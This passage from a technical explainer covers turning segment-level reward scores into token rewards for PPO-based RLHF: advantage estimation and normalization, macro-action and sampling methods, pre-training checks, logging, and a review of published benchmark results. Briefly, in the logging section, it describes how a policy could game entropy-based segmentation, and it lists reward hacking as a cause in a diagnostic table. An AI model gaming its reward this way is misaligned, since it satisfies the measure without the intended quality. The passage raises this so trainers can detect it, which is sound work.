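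Setting λ by response length makes most sense when the only reward comes at the end. With segment rewards, the distance to the next reward depends on segment length, which stays about the same in longer responses. A closer equivalent would be to set λ by the average segment length, for example so that GAE reaches two segments ahead. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Normalizing advantages across a batch

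Before the policy update, most PPO trainers subtract the mean of all token advantages in the batch and divide by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the rewards change scale. The statistics must leave out padding. If half the positions in a batch are padding with an advantage of zero, the standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2, and every real advantage is 41% too large after normalization.

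When each segment's reward is placed on its last token, 280 of the 300 tokens in the 20-segment example have a segment reward of zero. These zeros do no direct harm, because normalization acts on the advantages, which include later rewards. Subtracting a constant from all advantages also avoids the length effect of centring rewards. The constant cancels out on average, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the alternatives.

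This holds exactly only if every token has equal weight in the loss. Wu and colleagues first average the loss over the tokens of each response, which gives each token of a short response more weight. A constant then no longer cancels exactly, because earlier tokens help determine the response's length and therefore their own weight. The effect should be small if the critic is accurate, because the mean advantage is then close to zero.

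Dividing by the standard deviation has effects that depend on λ. Suppose, as a derivation, that the critic is exact and each of the 20 segments springs a surprise of +1 or −1 on its last token, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the advantages is then:

| λ | All tokens | Tokens of the first segment | Tokens of the last segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
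| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

At λ = 0, 14 of every 15 tokens have an advantage of zero. Normalization multiplies all advantages by almost 4, including any small critic errors on those 14 tokens. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.39 and affects far more tokens than the real signal does.

At λ = 1, tokens in the first segment have advantages 4.5 times as large as those in the last, only because more surprises follow them. Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch leaves that imbalance in place, so the noisiest tokens dominate the update. A response-level reward doesn't have this problem, since every token has the same surprise ahead of it. At λ = 0.95 the advantages are of similar size throughout the response, which may be another reason why Wu and colleagues' searches favored a lower λ for segment rewards.

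Normalization also hides a loss of signal. As the policy exhausts what it can learn from the reward model, the real differences in advantage between tokens shrink. Dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies what remains, which is increasingly noise. Logging the standard deviation before normalization shows when this is happening.

### One advantage for each segment

All of this assumes that each token is a separate action. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, instead group tokens into macro actions, and run PPO on those. The policy still generates one token at a time. Only the training step changes:

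1. Cut the response into macro actions.
2. Add up the token rewards inside macro action $j$ to get its reward $R_j$.
3. Read the critic only at the start of each macro action, and compute GAE over macro actions instead of tokens.
4. Multiply the probability ratios of the tokens in a macro action, and clip the product.

With $\omega_j$ for macro action $j$ and $s_j$ for the text before it, the main quantities are

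$$\delta_j = R_j + \gamma V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j), \qquad \rho_j = \prod_{y_t \in \omega_j} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If each scored segment is one macro action, last-token placement and an even split are equivalent, because both give the segment the same total reward. The even split also no longer biases the gradient, since every token in a segment gets the full segment reward. The bread answer has three actions with rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5. With a zero critic and λ = 0.95, their advantages are 1.00, 0.53 and −0.50, so "yeast" and "gas", both in the second segment, get 0.53. The reach of λ = 0.95 is now 20 segments instead of 20 tokens, so a λ tuned for tokens doesn't carry over to segments.

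The macro action boundaries have to match the scored segments. If the macro actions were blocks of five tokens, the second block would be "and releases gas that lifts", and the token "that" would get credit for the segment before it.

Chai and colleagues tested the method with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on summarization, dialogue and question answering, and with CodeGemma on programming. It matched the performance of ordinary RLHF 1.7 to 2 times faster and kept improving. They report gains of up to 30% in summarization and programming, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering. GPT-4 and human evaluators compared responses to only 50 prompts per task, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the method also had higher reward model scores, which were measured on up to 2,000 prompts.

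They tried several ways of cutting the text, including into phrases from a parser and at points chosen by perplexity. Blocks with a fixed number of tokens worked best, so it may not matter much for computing advantages whether an action is a meaningful phrase. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' argument for meaningful segments, which was about what a reward model can judge.

In a long segment, small changes in token probabilities can push the product of ratios past the clipping limit. If the policy raises the probability of each token by 2%, the ratio for a 15-token segment is 1.02¹⁵ ≈ 1.35. At ε = 0.2, the clip stops the gradient for the whole segment if its advantage is positive, while a clip on single tokens would not act. With segments of 10 to 22 tokens, a trainer could widen ε, or give each token its segment's advantage and clip the token ratios separately. The main experiments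 in *MA-RLHF* do not compare these options, and they use rewards for whole responses.

Yin and colleagues define a segment as one action in their equations, but they pass per-token rewards to an ordinary PPO routine. Their experiments therefore don't test segment rewards with segment advantages, which seems to be the most natural combination that nobody has tried.

### Estimating values by sampling continuations

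A trainer can also do without a critic and measure the values. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, argue that critics for language models are unreliable because every prompt is almost an environment of its own, and training provides only a few responses for each. Their method pauses at every segment boundary, samples several continuations from the current policy and averages their final rewards. The advantage of a segment is the difference between the averages at its two ends:

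$$A_k = \hat{V}(s_{k+1}) - \hat{V}(s_k)$$

The method has two versions. For short solutions, it places a boundary after every set number of tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, where a boundary is likely to matter, and samples separate continuations from each one. For long solutions, it arranges the samples in a tree, so continuations from a later point also help estimate the values of earlier points. An optional mask applies each segment's advantage only to its low-probability tokens, on the grounds that these are the real decisions.

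Guo and colleagues report that the first version is 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. They report that the second is 7 to 11 points more accurate than GRPO on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, when responses are limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens.

These tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards. To use the method with segment rewards, the trainer must add the segment's own reward, so that $A_k = R_k + \hat{V}(s_{k+1}) - \hat{V}(s_k)$. It must also score every continuation with the reward model.

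The larger obstacle is noise. With a binary reward, the average of eight continuations has a standard error of at most 0.18. With 20 independent segment rewards still to come, each with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √20/√8, or 1.6, which is larger than the standard deviation of a single segment reward. Reducing it to 0.5 would take 80 continuations at the first boundary. Even eight continuations at every boundary would require generating about 84 times as much text as the response contains. Sampling therefore suits a checkable final answer much better than a sum of segment scores, unless the rewards telescope to a single final score.

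### Reweighting one advantage for the whole response

S2T-RLHF, the 2026 method by Chen and colleagues that learns weights for tokens, computes one advantage for the whole response and then changes its size from token to token. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Subtract a baseline from the response-level reward to get a single advantage $A$.
2. Estimate each sentence's influence by deleting one word at a time, up to three times per sentence, and recording how the reward changes. A bargaining formula from game theory turns these influences into positive sentence shares that add up to one.
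3. Multiply each sentence's share by the token shares from the small network to get a weight $w_t$ for every token.
4. Scale the advantage by the token's weight relative to the average weight $\bar{w}$:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}\right)\right]$$

The constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the weights affect the advantages. (The paper calls it λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in GAE.) At μ = 0.5, a token with twice the average weight gets 1.5 times the advantage, and a token with a fifth of the average weight gets 0.6 times the advantage, unless clipping applies.

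With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method won 53.0% of its comparisons with ordinary RLHF, tied 10.5% and lost 36.5%. It also had the least volatile training signals in runs with three random seeds. Part of the higher win rate may come from the policy moving further in the same number of steps, since its final KL divergence from the reference model was higher than that of ordinary RLHF.

The weights are never negative, so every token's advantage has the same sign as $A$. If the bread answer is better than the baseline, PPO raises the probability of "that lifts dough." along with the rest of the answer, even though that segment's reward is −0.5. This caution is reasonable for a trainer who has only a response-level reward, because the sentence shares are rough estimates, but with a segment-level reward model it would discard the information about which segments were bad.

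## Testing the conversion and judging whether it helped

A faulty conversion rarely stops a training run. The average reward can rise for days even though every segment reward is placed one token too late. It takes less time and compute to look for such faults before training, by running the conversion on a few responses and replacing the reward model with a stub, a small function that returns fixed scores. If the stub returns the bread answer's scores, we can work out every correct output by hand.

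### Checks before the first update

The first test is to add up the token rewards in each segment before applying the KL penalty. With last-token placement or the even split, each sum should equal the segment's reward, which means 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5 for the bread answer. With repeated reward, the sums should be 1.0, 6.0 and −2.0. The code has to compare segment by segment, because a reward placed in the next segment by mistake still leaves the response's total at 1.0. The segment sums don't change if a reward is on the wrong token within its own segment, so it also helps to print the text up to each rewarded token and compare it with the splitter's output.

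The next check is that the mask leaves a reward of exactly zero at every prompt and padding position, with the KL penalty included. The test batch should mix short and long prompts and include a one-token response and another that fills the length limit, since padding errors often appear only when lengths differ.

Treating each response as a single segment should reproduce ordinary PPO. Yin and colleagues build their response-level reward model this way by setting the entropy cutoff to 1,000. No token can reach that value, because even a uniform choice among 128,000 tokens has an entropy of only 11.8 nats. (A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment.) When the ordinary trainer and the new code process the same sampled batch, their token rewards, advantages and first gradients should agree up to rounding. For this test, both must put the reward on the end marker, use the response-level mean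 and standard deviation, and have the same value clip. The even split must be off, since it would spread the single reward over the whole response.

The last arithmetic check duplicates a segment. Suppose "yeast eats sugar and releases gas" appears twice, and the stub gives the copy the same score of 1.36. The total reward should then change as follows:

| Reward | Original answer | With the copy |
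|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, summed | 2.76 | 4.12 |
| Prefix differences | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Changes in the running average | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Position-aware rewards, summed | 1.01 | 2.57 |
| Position-aware rewards, divided by T | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Only one of these rows matches what the trainer intended, though none is wrong in itself. In the fourth row, only 0.88 is the copy's own reward. The other 0.67 comes from the first two segments, whose normalized positions move towards the start. Running the same test with the real reward model, after the stub, shows whether that model gives a repeated segment a lower score, as it should.

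Two short training runs on a small model can test the whole loop, though this is a suggestion and not a published procedure. The first run sets every segment reward to zero, so the policy should stay close to the reference model. Advantage normalization has to be off for this run, because it would scale up the critic's small errors until they looked like a real signal. The second run gives every segment a constant reward of 0.1. Responses should gain segments if the trainer sums the rewards, and should stay roughly the same length if it divides by T.

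### What to log

Chen and colleagues evaluate the policy on a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, so a change in a curve can't come from a change of prompts. They record the KL divergence, the PPO objective, the spread of reward scores and the policy's entropy. A run with segment rewards needs several more measurements:

- the mean and standard deviation of the segment rewards, raw and normalized, in about ten bins of normalized position
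- the number of segments per response and the number of tokens per segment
- response length, and the share of responses that the length limit cuts off
- KL per token and per response, and the total KL penalty as a fraction of the gain in segment reward
- the standard deviation of the advantages before normalization
- the critic's explained variance, separately for early and late tokens

Explained variance is $1 - \text{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))/\text{Var}(G_t)$. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant. Squared error alone is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of segments even when the critic is equally good.

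Tokens per segment matters most when entropy determines where segments are cut. The reference model is frozen, but the policy writes its input. If the average segment reward is positive, the policy could raise its total reward by writing text that makes the reference model uncertain more often, which splits the same number of tokens into more segments. This possibility follows from the method's definition, and it would show up as a drop in the logged tokens per segment.

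| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Responses grow while the average raw score stays flat | Normalized rewards above zero on average | Refit the normalizer on current responses and see whether growth stops |
| Responses shrink from the first rounds | Normalized rewards below zero, or reward whitening | Turn whitening off, then check the average reward |
| Greetings disappear | One global mean for all positions | Compare average rewards for first and later segments |
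| Huge rewards on some openings | Std(p) close to zero | Plot reward size against p, then apply a floor |
| More responses reach the length limit | Segment reward on the end marker, or zero for fragments | Compare the totals of one response, finished and cut off |
| KL climbs quickly as reward rises | β too small for summed rewards | Repeat a short run with a larger β |
| Explained variance near zero for early tokens | Slow critic, perhaps from value clipping | Freeze the policy and fit the critic with and without the clip |
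| Tokens per segment fall at constant length | Extra cuts in the text | Cut the same responses at punctuation and compare totals |
| Total reward rises but judges prefer an older checkpoint | Sum replacing average, or reward hacking | See whether the average segment score fell or rose too |

In the last row, a falling average segment reward suggests that summing the rewards is the problem, because the policy is producing more segments of lower quality. If the average also rose, the reward model is giving higher rewards to text that the judges don't prefer.

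### The main benchmark comparison

These checks show only that PPO is optimizing the intended reward. Testing whether that reward produces a better policy than ordinary RLHF requires training a policy with each method and comparing the two.

Yin and colleagues did this with three starting models. Phi3-mini Instruct had already been through preference training, while the Phi3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B checkpoints had been through only supervised fine-tuning. For each level of detail, they trained a separate reward model, then ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o judged the other two benchmarks.

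| Starting model and rewards | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval reply length (characters) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, before PPO | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| One per response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 7.58 |
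| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| "Segment as Bandit" | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 | 30.9% | 7.38 |
| Phi3.1-mini, before PPO | 14.93% | 10.19% | 1,271 | 14.5% | 7.00 |
| One per response | 19.39% | 14.78% | 1,542 | 19.5% | 7.26 |
| Token | 22.48% | 19.25% | 1,687 | 23.2% | 7.43 |
| Segment | 26.19% | 23.85% | 1,795 | 28.5% | 7.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, before PPO | 16.31% | 9.50% | 1,221 | 10.4% | 6.82 |
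| One per response | 21.20% | 20.99% | 2,218 | 18.7% | 7.11 |
| Token | 23.84% | 20.87% | 1,744 | 26.0% | 7.13 |
| Segment | 25.11% | 28.57% | 2,264 | 30.4% | 7.15 |

Policies trained with segment rewards scored highest in every win-rate and MT-Bench column for all three models. Their lead over policies trained with response-level rewards on length-controlled AlpacaEval was 4.0 points for Phi3-mini, 6.8 for Phi3.1-mini and 3.9 for Llama-3-8B. If we treat the two policies' results as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2.1 points, so only the Phi3.1-mini lead is clear on its own. But segment rewards led for all three models, so luck in the choice of prompts is a less likely explanation.

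On Arena-Hard the leads were 2.7, 9.0 and 11.7 points, with standard errors just under 3. Length may account for part of these leads. The segment policy's answers were 5% shorter than the response-level policy's for Phi3-mini, where the lead was small, but 12% longer for Phi3.1-mini and 20% longer for Llama-3-8B, where the leads were large. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the token-reward policy trained from Llama-3-8B wrote slightly longer answers than the segment policy (622 tokens against 616) and still scored 4.4 points lower.

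The comparison between sentence rewards and a single response-level reward also depends on length. The sentence-reward policy wrote the longest replies in the main comparison and scored higher than the response-level policy on uncorrected AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. It scored lower only after the length correction. The label "sentence" is also misleading, because the splitter cuts at commas, colons and semicolons as well as full stops, so many of the segments are clauses.

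### Better scores or earlier rewards?

The segment-reward and response-level policies differ in several ways at once: their reward models, when rewards arrive, how they are normalized and how they are placed on tokens. The segment-reward policy also has a wider value clip, and the same β restrains the policy less because the segment rewards add up. The paper reports no KL divergence for the trained policies, so the segment policies may simply have moved further from their starting models.

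"Segment as Bandit" isolates one of these factors by giving the policy only the average segment score. If the gain came from the segment-level model scoring whole responses better, this policy should have beaten the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The two were practically equal on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and "Segment as Bandit" was slightly behind on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so better scoring of whole responses seems an unlikely source of the gain.

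That leaves a difference of 3.9 points between "Segment as Bandit" and the full method, which Yin and colleagues attribute to denser rewards. But the full method also replaces an average with a sum and changes the normalizer, the value clip and the effective KL penalty. In the ablations, the same segment-level model with a different normalizer or placement produced policies that scored below the response-level policy on length-controlled AlpacaEval, so denser rewards alone were evidently not enough.

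Choosing settings on the test benchmarks can also inflate a method's score. Yin and colleagues tried four normalizers, three placements and four entropy cutoffs on these same benchmarks and mention no separate prompts for choosing among them. A response-level reward has no such settings. If four variants are equally good and each result has an independent random error of 1.5 points, the best of the four will score about 1.5 points above their average by luck. Such luck can't explain the large gap between normalizers, but it could explain part of a four-point lead.

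The preprint reports no repeated seeds or error bars, so readers can't tell how much the results of PPO runs with identical settings vary. No people judged the responses, so the results also depend on how well the GPT-4 models' preferences match human ones.

### Earlier evidence from people and a toxicity scorer

Wu and colleagues' older experiments are stronger on two of these points, since they averaged automatic scores over three training runs and also used human judges. Their detoxification task comes closest to isolating the effect of reward timing, because the sentence-reward and single-reward versions used the same scorer and their total rewards differed only by a constant. Sentence rewards produced less toxic text than the single reward without making it less varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.949 with sentence rewards and 0.943 with the single reward.

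However, the toxicity scorer was also the reward model. The result shows that PPO optimized this scorer better with sentence rewards, but readers might not see as large a drop in toxicity. An independent scorer or a human panel would have settled that.

In question answering, human judges compared the fine-grained policy with ordinary preference-based RLHF on 200 test questions. Overall, they preferred the fine-grained policy on 61 and ordinary RLHF on 49. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the fine-grained policy is better. The difference in completeness was clearer, with the fine-grained policy winning 19.5% of comparisons and losing 9.5%. One of its three reward models scored completeness, so this advantage may come from what the rewards measured rather than when they arrived.

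### A 2026 follow-up with one fixed reward model

Chen and colleagues used the same response-level reward model for every version and changed only how they distributed its score. This removed one confounder, so their work tests whether finer credit assignment helps when the underlying judgement stays the same. It isn't a replication, because they used no segment-level reward model and reweighted advantages instead of placing rewards on tokens.

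Their full method, S2T-RLHF, beat ordinary RLHF with other models besides Gemma-2-9B, the policy in their main experiments. GPT-4o-mini preferred it by 58.1% to 28.4% with the smaller Gemma-2-2B and by 56.8% to 29.8% with Qwen3-4B. In other tests they replaced parts of the method with simpler rules and compared each version with ordinary RLHF:

| Shares between sentences | Shares within sentences | Win | Loss |
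|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining formula | Learned weights | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Equal | Learned weights | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| Proportional to length | Learned weights | 51.1% | 41.3% |
| Bargaining formula | Equal | 48.5% | 39.1% |

Giving every sentence an equal share of the reward keeps much of the advantage over ordinary RLHF, even though equal shares don't show which sentences were good. A more elaborate allocation between sentences may therefore add little.

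The judge's verdicts are also not very consistent. The version that splits each sentence's reward equally among its tokens beat ordinary RLHF, yet the full method beat that version by a wider margin than it beat ordinary RLHF. This inconsistency makes differences of a few points between variants hard to trust.

Chen and colleagues measured training stability over three seeds. In the first 1,000 steps, the average change in the PPO objective between checkpoints was 0.001 for S2T-RLHF and 0.011 for ordinary RLHF. The reported spreads were larger than these averages, at 0.013 and 0.034, so the claim of a tenfold improvement in stability is weak.

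Some of the S2T-RLHF results are evidence against assigning credit very finely. In one run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about three times the default, the two methods that divide a response's reward directly among tokens, ABC and SCAR, drifted steadily from the reference model while their training reward fell below zero. S2T-RLHF stayed stable at the same setting. But the preference tests don't consistently favor sentences over tokens. With a larger reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF lost to ABC on two of five datasets and to SCAR on one. That judge also comes from the same family as the reward model used in training, so the two may share some mistakes.

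The methods trained for the same number of steps, but each step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF and 11.7 seconds with ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF could therefore have made about 80% more updates in the same computing time. Most of the extra time went to repeated reward model calls on altered responses, which a segment-level reward model doesn't need.

### A comparison that would separate the choices

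To find out which step of the conversion helps, a trainer could run a series of versions in which each differs from the previous one in as little as possible. The design below is a proposal:

| Version | Reward model | Reward | New element |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Response-level | One normalized score at the end | Baseline |
| B | Segment-level | Average segment score at the end | Reward model |
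| C | Segment-level | Sum of normalized segment rewards at the end | Objective |
| D | Segment-level | Each segment reward on its segment's last token | Timing |
| E | Segment-level | Each segment reward split evenly | Placement within segments |

The most informative comparison is between C and D. Both give every response the same total reward, so at the same β they have the same best policy, and any difference must come from how well PPO learns. Yin and colleagues trained versions corresponding to A, B, D and E, but not C. Their version of D scored 1.2 points below B on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 8.2 points above it on Arena-Hard. Without C, their results don't show how much of either difference came from the earlier rewards and how much from the sum.

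Position-aware normalization complicates this step slightly, because adding text changes the rewards of earlier segments. In C, the tokens that add the text get credit for that change, while in D they don't. Computing the statistics by segment number instead of normalized position would remove this difference. To test the normalizer, the trainer could repeat D with global statistics and with no centring, changing nothing else.

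For C, D and E, one value of β is enough. A and B have smaller rewards, so a fair comparison uses checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model. A low λ puts a reward at the end of a long response at a disadvantage, so one set of runs could use λ = 1 throughout, and a second could tune λ for each version with the same number of trials. The tuning should use prompts that don't appear in the final test.

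The number of seeds needed depends on how much PPO runs vary, which the published work on segment rewards does not establish. If final win rates had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, five runs per version would detect a true difference of 3 points about 80% of the time. Testing all five versions would then take 25 runs, which is practical for a model of 3.8 billion parameters but would require a lot of compute for a large one. If there is only enough compute for fewer runs, it would be best to use them on C and D.

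Human judges should compare the versions' responses without knowing which version produced each one, and a second analysis should include only pairs whose two responses are similar in length. The comparison should also cover several checkpoints, because faster learning and a better final policy are different benefits. If D leads C early on but C catches up, segment rewards have reduced the number of training samples PPO needs without improving the final policy.
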